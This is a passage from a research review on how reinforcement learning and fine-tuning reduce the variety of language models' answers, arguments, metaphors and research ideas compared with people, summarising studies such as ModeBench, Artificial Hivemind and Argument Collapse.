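| Omni-MATH | Base | 10.2 | 22.4 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| Omni-MATH | Trained | 25.1 | 36.8 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500 | Trained | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Trained | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |

The gains on one attempt are large, and the losses at 256 attempts are mostly small. On AIME 2025, the gap is two problems out of 30. The reversal is common in these experiments but doesn't always happen. On MATH-500, Zhou's trained model scored 97.2% at 256 attempts, slightly above its base model's 96.2%.

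Zhou reports that the losses on Omni-MATH came from problems that the base model solved less than 10% of the time but could usually solve in 256 attempts. On these problems, success within 256 attempts fell by 39 percentage points. This fits the sampling explanation, but the figures are hard to reconcile. Zhou counts an average of 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 in the aggregate results, and a loss of that size should have lowered the overall score by much more than 0.8 points. The reported size of the loss is therefore less believable than the pattern.

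Zhou also tried a KL penalty in a single run. The penalty raised success within 256 attempts from 68.4% to 70.3% but lowered success on one attempt from 25.0% to 23.8%. It also roughly halved the loss on rarely solved problems, which suggests that it helps but is not enough.

Longer training seems to worsen the trade-off between average accuracy and success over many attempts. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised average accuracy on two harder tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They call this overtraining. A model that solves a problem once in eight tries would almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can hardly improve the many-attempt score, but it can still make the model's answers more alike.

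### New solutions or reweighted ones

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. The trained models' reasoning was fairly probable under their base models. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a test of whether training has expanded a model's abilities. Its abilities have grown if, given the same large number of attempts as before, it solves problems it previously couldn't. Otherwise, training has mainly shifted probability among answers the model could already produce.

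One objection is that a base model can reach a correct answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The paper also proves that GRPO favours correct reasoning under certain assumptions, mainly that correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

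Lucky guesses probably do not explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for school mathematics problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The reversal also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. But the hand-checked sample was small. Wen and colleagues could check far more solutions, but they used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge them, and it may have marked down a base model's untidy but valid reasoning.

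Yuan and colleagues looked for new solutions by tracking problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, which hid the gains in the overall score. When they trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did on harder tests. These updates could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, so probability presumably moved to solutions that the model had rarely or never sampled.

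A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. A language model gives every text some probability, so strictly speaking, all training reweights texts that the model could already produce. What matters in practice is how rare a solution was before training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create new abilities by improving the separate steps of a task. Suppose a solution needs five steps, and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It would complete all five about once in 3,000 tries. If training on easier problems raised each rate to 90%, the model would complete all five 59% of the time. The combined solution would be new to a user, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

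### Variety among correct solutions

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model has one solution or twenty. In October 2026, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, introduced ModeBench, a set of tasks with many correct solutions that a program can tell apart. The tasks include colouring a network so that connected points differ, reaching a target number by arithmetic, and writing short Python programs. If q is each solution's share of a model's correct answers, their measure of variety is:

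variety = 1 − sum of q²

One measure of diversity is the probability that two correct answers from a model use different solutions. It is 0 if the model always gives the same solution and 0.5 if it divides its correct answers evenly between two. The measure excludes wrong answers, so a model cannot score higher just by being right more often.

When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with three RLVR methods on each of five kinds of task, variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22.

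These losses look much larger than those in the Olmo 3 models, where reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model removed only 7% of the variety in meaning. But the two studies used different measures and training. ModeBench counts specific solutions, whereas the Olmo 3 study compared embeddings, which can place two different solutions to the same problem close together. The ModeBench models also trained on a narrow set of tasks, with eight passes through the same 384 problems for each.

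d'Aliberti and colleagues explain the collapse with a feedback loop like the one that Sinha and colleagues describe. As a solution gets rarer, the chance of sampling it and its expected effect on training both approach zero, so a model seldom recovers a solution it has nearly lost. A KL penalty preserved more variety in a smaller Qwen2.5 model, but on average at a cost in the number of problems solved. It could also only preserve variety that the starting model already had.

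The newest models in the study were accurate but repetitive. Seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, correctly answered 99.1% of the questions and had an average variety of 0.23. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters scored 0.57 for variety but solved only 27.3% of its problems. The researchers did not compare the leading models with their base models, so these figures do not show how much of the repetition comes from RLVR.

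Asking for more answers did little to reveal the missing solutions. The researchers sampled 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and got only one to four different solutions to a typical Python problem that had several hundred. On the hardest colouring problems they gave the model, all 1,024 answers were correct, but eight attempts at the same problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings.

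## Arguments and viewpoints that models seldom produce

If one chatbot keeps giving the same answer, asking another helps only if it answers differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots' answers differ. They took 26,070 requests from real chatbot conversations, all with many acceptable answers, such as requests for a slogan or a story. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Their main results cover 25 of the models.

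A model's answers to the same request were usually very similar, with an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise a line of iPhone cases.

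These scores need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to different requests. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they would score higher than that even if their ideas had nothing in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, using answers from 43 of the original models. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. For answers from a single model with min-p sampling, Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8. Models therefore seem to repeat ideas, but a similarity of 0.8 is weak evidence that two particular answers make the same point.

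Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. It could be as low as one if each model's style and content were entirely its own, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The models therefore overlap a good deal but are far from interchangeable.

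### The metaphor about time

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The paper originally described the answers as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The current version describes two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot, which is a more modest claim because such a plot discards most of the differences between the answers.

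Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to identify the metaphor for time in each answer. Of 2,150 answers from the 43 original models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief, and 3.3% weaving. Of 750 answers from 15 other models, most of them newer, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver.

Many of the rare metaphors in the newer set came from answers that offered several metaphors instead of choosing one. There were 132 such answers out of 750, and most came from five models. Among answers that chose one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the results for time overstate how much models agree in general.

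Nobody has a good measure of how often people would choose the river as a metaphor for time, though it has been a common one since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests by asking crowd workers, but left the submissions out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### First answers from models and people

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided both problems by asking for single words, which can be compared exactly, and by using human answers from before chatbots existed. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

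For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with published records of the first answers that American undergraduates gave around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The models almost never gave some ordinary human answers. "Orange" was the first fruit for 14% of the students, but models named it only 3 times in 828. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

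Each model answered eight times, while each student gave only one first answer, so Parikh also ran the comparison using only each model's most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer accounted for 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The concentration therefore comes from agreement between models as well as repetition within them. But many of the 105 models are successive versions from the same company, so their answers are not independent.

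Models that avoid the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard. When 44 of the models were asked for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

### Why rival companies' models agree

Models from different companies may give similar answers because their developers trained them on the same web text, fine-tuned them on answers from the same teacher models, or used ratings from people with similar tastes. Companies publish little of their training data, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

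Base models already share some preferences. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) asked three of them to complete sentences such as "time is". With a plain introduction, the Llama 3.1 base model gave varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of its answers compared time to a river. The Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models mostly compared time to a thief, but all three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

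These preferences could come from human writing, but recent base models were also trained on text written by or for chatbots. Word frequency explains little of the agreement. Of the 96 categories in Parikh's census, only 14 had a top answer that was also the answer most common in ordinary text. "Potato" is more common in ordinary text than "carrot", yet carrots made up 92% of the vegetables named and potatoes less than 1%.

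SFT then makes the shared favourites much more frequent. Parikh tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model after each stage of training. The share of its answers that matched the 105 models' favourites rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT, then was 58% after preference training and 57% after reinforcement learning. Part of the increase during SFT came from the model learning to answer the question. When Parikh compared the probabilities of the leading answers directly, the base model already ranked the favourite first in 68% of categories, and SFT did not raise that figure.

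Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can reveal and strengthen a preference but cannot introduce one. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, then repeated the training with one metaphor added for each test topic. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison rose to between 48 and 92% of its answers. Adding a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model still compared time to a river most often.

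However, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to the model. Their conclusion is therefore too strong for real fine-tuning sets, which have millions of examples and can repeat an idea hundreds of times. Parikh's "serendipity" is a possible case. The Olmo 3.1 base model never produced the word in 199 tries, though it may have given it a probability of about 1%, too low to show up reliably in that many tries. After SFT on 2.15 million examples, 395 of which contain the word, it was the most common answer, at 14%. Later training reduced it to 2%.

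If one fine-tuning set can do this, models from several companies could end up giving the same answers most often because they were trained on answers from the same teacher model. Parikh found some sign that models inherit particular answers. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar uncommon answers belonged to the same family, compared with about 43 expected if answers were drawn at random from those of similar popularity. This supports inheritance within a company's models, but there is no equally direct evidence that models from different companies inherit answers from a shared teacher. Jiang and colleagues list model-written training data as one possible cause but leave the question open.

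Preference training added little to the agreement in these open models. It could still matter indirectly, because most teacher models have had preference training themselves. If so, comparing a student's training stages would make the raters' influence look like an effect of SFT.

Models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests shared web text, similar preference training and similar architecture as causes. The correlations are weaker evidence of similarity between the models than they seem, because measuring errors against the same outcomes creates some correlation by itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no training data.

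### Arguments in public debates

Agreement on trees and metaphors may be weak evidence of agreement on political and moral questions. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by models and people on the same contested questions. It used 195 debates from Room for Debate, a New York Times series that ran until 2018 and had several invited writers answer each question. These debates contain 1,039 essays, with a median length of 352 words. It also used 61 forums from Boston Review, a magazine that commissions replies to a lead essay. The forums contain 448 replies, with a median length of 1,150 words. The study left out questions whose answers change quickly with events.

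The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. Each model wrote essays under three conditions:

- In the question-only condition, it received the question and wrote one essay at a time.
- In the variety condition, it wrote a set of essays in one go, with instructions to vary the arguments, reasons and structure as widely as possible.
- In the position condition, it received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and wrote an essay from that person's point of view.

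A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument from each essay and judged how much it overlapped with the others in the same debate. An argument is unique if it does not overlap substantially with any other in its group. Large groups contain more chances for a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated how often an argument would be unique in a random sample of m arguments from the group:

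unique rate = average of C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1) over all arguments

n is the size of the group, d is the number of other arguments that overlap with the one in question, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For main arguments, m is five, or the number of human writers if that is smaller. Suppose two of nine writers share an argument and the other seven each have their own. If a sample of five contains one of the pair, the other is absent half the time, so the unique rate is (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or 89%.

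In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' main arguments in the question-only condition. In the Boston Review forums, the rates were 78.6% for people and 18.4% for models, and people had the higher rate in 58 of the 61 forums. In the New York Times debates, 77% of the models' arguments overlapped with at least one human argument.

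In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, the models repeated some arguments and missed others. The table lists some of the main arguments and how many writers or models made each one.

| Main argument | Writers (of 9) | Models, question only (of 5) | Models, variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep basic hygiene, but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
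| Teach and enforce hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The obsession began in the 19th century, and advertising keeps it alive | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suburban rules and control are futile, and peace comes from accepting life's mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred, beyond what psychology explains | 1 | 0 | 1 |
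| Extreme cleanliness gets in the way of human connection | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models made the same hedged call for moderation, a reasonable answer that two of the nine writers also gave. The arguments the models rarely produced, such as the one about religious ritual, mostly change the subject of the debate instead of answering yes or no. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they inspected other debates. Models usually produced the broad, direct answers and more often missed specific examples, narrow proposals and framings that came from one writer's interests.

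### How large the gap is

The difference between 65.3% and 3.4% overstates how much narrower models are than people in general. Editors invited the human writers, presumably in part because their views differed. A random group of newspaper readers would probably repeat one another more often.

The units also differ, because each writer contributed one essay, while Kim and colleagues chose one representative argument for each model from several essays. This removes some of each model's less common arguments. Representative arguments from five groups of people would also tend to be more alike than the arguments of five individuals. The 3.4% therefore describes the models' typical arguments, and single essays drawn at random might vary more.

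Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gap. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of arguments by hand. The model judge agreed with each of them on whether the overlap was substantial for 93% of pairs, and they agreed with each other for 90%. The models also don't seem to have been simply repeating debates from their training text. In the six most recent Boston Review forums, most of which appeared after at least one model's training data ended, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments.

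### Asking for varied arguments

Models gave much more varied arguments when the prompt asked for variety. The unique rate within each model's own set was then 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. The writers' rate of 65.3% falls within this range.

Even with more variety, the models missed some of the human arguments. Each model produced only 50 to 55% of the distinct arguments in a debate, and all five together produced 73.9%. Together they produced 98.1% of the arguments that more than one writer had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made.

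People might not do better. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with a second group of writers, but the unique rate allows a rough estimate. If 65.3% of arguments have no match among four other writers, and every pair of writers is equally likely to agree, then each pair has about a 10% chance of agreeing. Five new writers would then match about 41% of the original arguments, fewer than a single model matched with a set of about the same size. The true figure could be higher, since editors who avoid duplicates within a debate might still choose similar people for a second group. But the estimate suggests that reaching half of the arguments may be normal for such a small sample, rather than a failure particular to models.

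Depending on the model, 40 to 52% of the main arguments in the variety condition had no counterpart in the human essays on the same question. Each debate had only about five writers, too few to show whether these arguments are new, unusual, or common but missing from the sample.

### Stance, supporting reasons and structure

Essays with the same main argument can still differ in how firmly they state it, what reasons they give and how they develop it. The table gives percentages for the New York Times debates.

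| Measure | Writers | Question only | Variety | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays with a strong stance | 76.1 | 63.4 | 66.4 | – |
| Unique supporting reasons, same main argument | 41.0 | 9.1 | 22.9 | 18.4 |
| Supporting paragraphs followed by a proposal | 12.3 | 29.4 | – | – |
| Paragraphs that mainly argue | 71.5 | – | 89.7 | 89.1 |

The stance figures come from the 97 debates with two clear sides. In the question-only condition, 56.1% of the models' essays supported the proposition, compared with 49.7% of the writers'. Asking for variety brought the models to 49.6%, but their essays were still less likely than the writers' to take a strong stance. Writers invited by a newspaper to debate have good reason to be forceful, so ordinary people might be closer to the models. The labels are also less reliable here, as the model judge agreed with a researcher on only 14 of 20 essays.

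Kim and colleagues compared supporting reasons in 16 debates where at least three writers and all five models had made the same main argument. Even in these debates, the models repeated one another's reasons far more than the writers did. Giving models a human writer's position helped only a little. When five models received the same writer's position, 6.8% of their reasons were unique, compared with an average of 18.4% when one model received different writers' positions. The result was similar for the longer Boston Review essays, where 42.2% of the writers' reasons were unique, compared with 16.3% of the models'.

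Writers also gave reasons that named a particular case or a concrete remedy more often than models did. One used Hurricane Sandy to argue that flood protection was inadequate, and another called for bicycle lanes separated from traffic by a physical barrier. Models more often appealed to unnamed research, abstract ideas such as externalities, or the interests of several groups at once. General reasons fit many essays, which may be why models repeat them so often. They are also harder to check than claims about a specific event.

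Models tended to open with their main claim, support it and move quickly to a proposal. Human writers spent longer on support and used more explanation and storytelling. The exact rates for proposals are uncertain because the two researchers who labelled a sample of paragraphs agreed on a paragraph's role only 54% of the time. They agreed 84% of the time on whether a paragraph was argument, explanation, narrative or description, so the last row of the table is more reliable.

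### Automatic raters and common arguments

If developers train models with raters that favor common arguments, rare arguments will become rarer. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic raters, including two reward models trained on human preferences, on essays from 102 debates. They compared essays whose main argument was unique within the debate to essays whose main argument overlapped with others.

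All six raters favoured the common arguments. Depending on the rater, these won in 59 to 75% of debates for human essays and 62 to 72% for models' essays. Eleven of the twelve results were statistically significant. Typicality bias would produce this pattern, but an argument may also be common because it is good. One rater, which judged the essays on 15 aspects of argument quality, also preferred the common arguments, although less strongly than most of the others.

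The raters also tended to prefer models' essays to human essays with an equivalent main argument. Both reward models did so in every debate tested. A reward model for creative writing was the exception, with a nearly even split.

Jiang and colleagues compared automatic raters with people by collecting 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The automatic scores matched the average human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Some of this mismatch is inevitable, since correlations tend to fall when answers differ little in quality. It could still matter, because training can greatly amplify small differences in reward.

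### Book reviews and fan fiction

Goodreads reviewers and fan fiction writers write without being invited by an editor, so comparing models with them is a different test from comparing models with the essayists. For book reviews, Majer and colleagues found that models' opinions were more favourable and less varied than people's. With a plain request, GPT-4.1 gave books an average of 4.07 stars out of five, compared with 3.52 from people, and its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.57, compared with 1.30. When the model wrote as different people, its average fell to 3.48, close to the human one, but the standard deviation rose only to 0.70, so strong opinions were still rarer than in human reviews.

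The researchers identified five perspectives for each book. The models' reviews contained on average between 1.4 and 2.5 of them, depending on the model and the prompt, while a separate human sample contained nearly all. Prompting GPT-4.1 to write as different people raised its average from 1.7 to 2.5, but doing the same with the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, slightly lowered its average. The human sample may have been larger, since the researchers set aside 500 human reviews per book and generated 100 with each model. That could explain a few missing perspectives, but hardly half or more of them.

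Yang and colleagues studied which human answers language models fail to match. They tested uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated nouns and Harry Potter fan fiction, and sorted the human answers into ten bands, from typical to unusual, by how close they were to other human answers. A second human sample also matched unusual answers less well, since these are harder for anyone to match. But in all three tasks, the models came closest to that sample on typical answers and were furthest behind it on unusual ones.

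A higher temperature increased coverage. For the rope, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage from 21% to 50%, while the share of the models' answers that resembled any human answer fell from 97% to 92%. Combining models also helped, but each added model contributed less, and the combined answers still covered less than one human sample of the original size. Yang and colleagues tested only open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models might do better, although size gave no consistent advantage within this range.

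The fan fiction shows most clearly what the unusual answers contain. The researchers compared 1,085 human passages that had a close match among one model's stories with 915 that did not. The matched passages were 30 percentage points more likely to name a character from the books and 20 points more likely to name a familiar place. The unmatched passages more often included characters from outside the series. Romances between men and women were 6 points more common in the matched passages, while romances between men were 3 points less common, a difference that could be due to chance.

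Even a matched passage could describe different events from the closest model story. Two people and two language models compared such pairs and judged the events clearly similar 32% of the time, compared with 42% for pairs of neighbouring human passages.

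## Explanations and ideas that models favour and miss

The debate essays show which arguments models seldom make, but not why. A model may be unable to form an explanation, it may be able to form it but give it a low probability, or the prompt may steer it towards another kind of answer. If the explanation appears when a researcher draws more samples or asks differently, the model was able to form it. If it appears when the researcher only removes a suggestive word from the prompt, the prompt was the main cause. If it doesn't appear even when the model has all the evidence and the prompt asks for it directly, inability is the most likely cause.

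### Video clips with an unstated point

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, collected 1,000 short social media videos that make a joke or comment without stating it. In one cartoon, an artist holds a sheet of paper upright, sees the sitter, and turns the paper sideways, implying that the sitter is too wide for a normal portrait. Five annotators watched every clip and agreed on a short explanation of its point. Eight systems built on open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, also explained the clips.

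None of the systems mentioned that the paper was turned. One described the shirts, the easel and the background. The best system overall made up a story in which the sitter dislikes the finished picture. Across all 1,000 clips, a model judge found that this system captured the human annotators' meaning 61% of the time, and the worst system 6%. The judge accepted 99.7% of the human explanations used as a baseline, which somewhat overstates how well people do, because the annotators dropped any clip whose meaning they could not agree on.

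In their explanations, models also favoured words such as "video", "scene", "screen" and "person", while people favoured "because", "literally", "supposedly" and "instead". Models tended to describe what was on the screen, while people wrote the inference that gives it meaning. The prompt is unlikely to be the cause, since it told the models to explain the underlying meaning and not just describe what happens.

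Models reused three-word phrases far more than people did. In one set of human explanations, typically 5.4% of the three-word phrases in an explanation also appeared in the set's explanations of other clips. In a second human set, the figure was 7.6%, and for the models it was between 14.8% and 23.8%. Wang and colleagues compared equal amounts of text from each source, so that longer explanations would not raise a model's rate. With two-word phrases, however, the human explanations no longer had the lowest rate.

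Models missed some of the jokes because of poor perception. All eight systems did worse on the 235 clips whose point depends on the picture than on the 650 whose point is in the soundtrack, mostly in speech, while people did equally well on both. Perception mattered less for the soundtrack clips, where models often had the words they needed and still missed the point. On these clips, a language model given only a transcript and the on-screen text scored 4.6 out of 12, compared with 5.4 for a model in the same family that received the whole video. Human explanations scored 8.0 across all the clips.

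A matching test suggests that models may encode some information that does not appear in their output. Wang and colleagues used a model's internal representations to find the clip that each written explanation described. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni ranked the right clip first out of 1,000 for 18% of explanations, far above chance. After further training on matching, it did so for 84%. This is weak evidence of understanding, because an explanation often names people or objects in the clip, and a model could match those without identifying the joke. Each system also explained each clip only once, so a model that explains a joke correctly one time in ten would usually get the same score on it as a model that never does.

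### Effort, ability, difficulty or luck

When the prompt lists the possible explanations, a model no longer has to think of them, and its choice shows only which ones it prefers. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, used this approach to study how models explain success and failure. Their prompts described a person who had, for example, won a national mathematics competition, and offered four causes. Psychologists call effort and ability internal causes, and luck and the difficulty of the task external ones. The researchers measured a model's preference from the probabilities it gave the four options:

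d = (p(effort) + p(ability)) − (p(difficulty) + p(luck))

If a model gives effort a probability of 0.4, ability 0.3, difficulty 0.1 and luck 0.2, then d is 0.4, a moderate preference for internal causes. A high d is flattering after a success and unflattering after a failure.

The three models compared explained successes and failures differently. Aya Expanse, with 8 billion parameters, favoured difficulty and luck as explanations for both, and chose ability least. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 relied most on effort. Llama also attributed success more to effort than to ability.

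The preferences varied with the gender, race, religion and nationality of the person described, which the prompts indicated partly through names. Raj and colleagues conclude that models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, while White and Black men both received mostly external ones. Models often attributed the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to internal causes, though these nationalities do not form an obvious marginalised group.

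Adding a second person with the same result made all three models attribute failure to internal causes more often. Aya and Llama did the same for success, but Qwen more often attributed success to luck and easy tasks, with the largest shift for East Asian people.

The prompts contain no information about how hard anyone worked, so no answer is correct. Differences between groups are still evidence of bias, but they do not show whether models are more biased than people. The study also provides little evidence about the explanations a model would write without a list of four causes to choose from. A model asked why someone won no prize in a competition might reply that she never entered, which fits none of the four.

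### Research ideas

Ideas from researchers and models are easier to compare when both start from the same earlier work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, used 11,683 papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model picked a handful of earlier studies that had probably led to its main idea. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those studies and each proposed an idea.

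Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave each idea two labels. One label is the reason for doing the work:

- contradictory findings
- a missing explanation
- assumptions that are too narrow
- missing evidence
- separate lines of research that nobody has connected
- a risk of failure or bias
- a shortage of money, data, time or computing power

The other label is the method:

- combining existing work
- extending it to new conditions
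- making it more reliable
- deriving a formal result
- measuring something systematically
- building a tool or system
- searching for a better solution

The human ideas were spread fairly evenly over these labels, while the models' were concentrated on connecting and combining. Unconnected research motivated 12.1% of human ideas and 47 to 64% of model ideas, depending on the model. Combining existing work was the method for 5.1% of human ideas and 23 to 39% of model ideas. Both gaps were larger in machine learning (see table).

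| Source of ideas | Unconnected research: machine learning | Unconnected research: *Nature Communications* | Combining: machine learning | Combining: *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 14.0% | 10.2% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 35.2% | 35.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 38.1% | 46.5% | 11.1% |
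| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.9% | 54.2% | 37.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 24.3% | 59.9% | 16.4% |

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini reduce each idea to one sentence, then compared the main verbs in ideas from people and from two of the models. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.4% of the human ones. "Replace" was the main verb in 9.1% of human ideas and 0.9% of the models', and "decouple" in 2.3% of human ideas and 0.2% of the models'. People also proposed formalising something more often. To take an invented example, a model that had read about two ways to shrink a neural network might propose a framework that uses both, while a researcher might replace the one step that makes the first method slow.

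Nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals set out to connect separate lines of research, even though GPT-5.4-mini rated them as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones. Vague or poor ideas therefore do not fully explain this narrowness.

The size of the gap is less certain. The human ideas come from finished papers, and a project that began by combining two methods may centre on the one component that needed changing by the time it is published. The model that summarised the papers also had instructions to look for each paper's innovation and departure from earlier work. GPT-5.4-mini's labels seem reasonable, as two of the researchers largely agreed with them on a sample of 150 papers. But the researchers saw the labels before deciding whether to accept them, which tends to raise agreement.

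The prompt could also have encouraged combinations, because it described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas". Chen and colleagues tested this with more neutral wording. The share of ideas based on unconnected research fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the original wording was not the main cause. The new prompt still gave the model several papers and asked for one idea based only on them, which also encourages the model to connect them. Giving the model a single earlier paper would be a better test.

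More information and more reasoning did not help either. The two models proposed connecting separate research more often when they worked from summaries of the full papers instead of the abstracts. Reasoning before answering also raised the share of such proposals, from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

These results suggest that the models can produce the rarer kinds of ideas but are unlikely to. Only 0.9% of the two models' approximately 23,000 ideas had "replace" as the main verb, but that is still about 200 ideas. The count does not show whether those ideas were as good as the human ones.

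### Product ideas across many sessions

A model's list of ideas can look varied and still closely resemble the lists it gives other people. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions each suggested ten fitness products, one at a time. The researchers sorted the ideas by area of fitness, psychological need and product type, using 28 categories that allow 810 combinations. The table's last column covers sessions in which GPT-4o answered as a randomly chosen ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

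| Measure | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o as ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New categories with each further idea in a list | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Categories covered by ten first ideas | 14.29 | 8.71 | 14.05 |
| Combinations covered by all 990 ideas | 208 | 89 | 208 |

Within a single list, GPT-4o moved on to new categories as quickly as a person did. Its lists resembled one another because the sessions started with similar ideas. Ten people's first ideas covered about 14 categories, compared with about 9 for ten GPT-4o sessions.

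Deng and colleagues explain this with two mechanisms. The first is a loss of what they call knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different knowledge. A model's training merges text from millions of people into one distribution, and every session draws on it. The second is fixation, in which early ideas steer later ones. Once a list contains a device that tracks progress, the model reads that idea before writing the next one and may add more such devices. People fixate too, so this mechanism does not explain the gap between people and GPT-4o.

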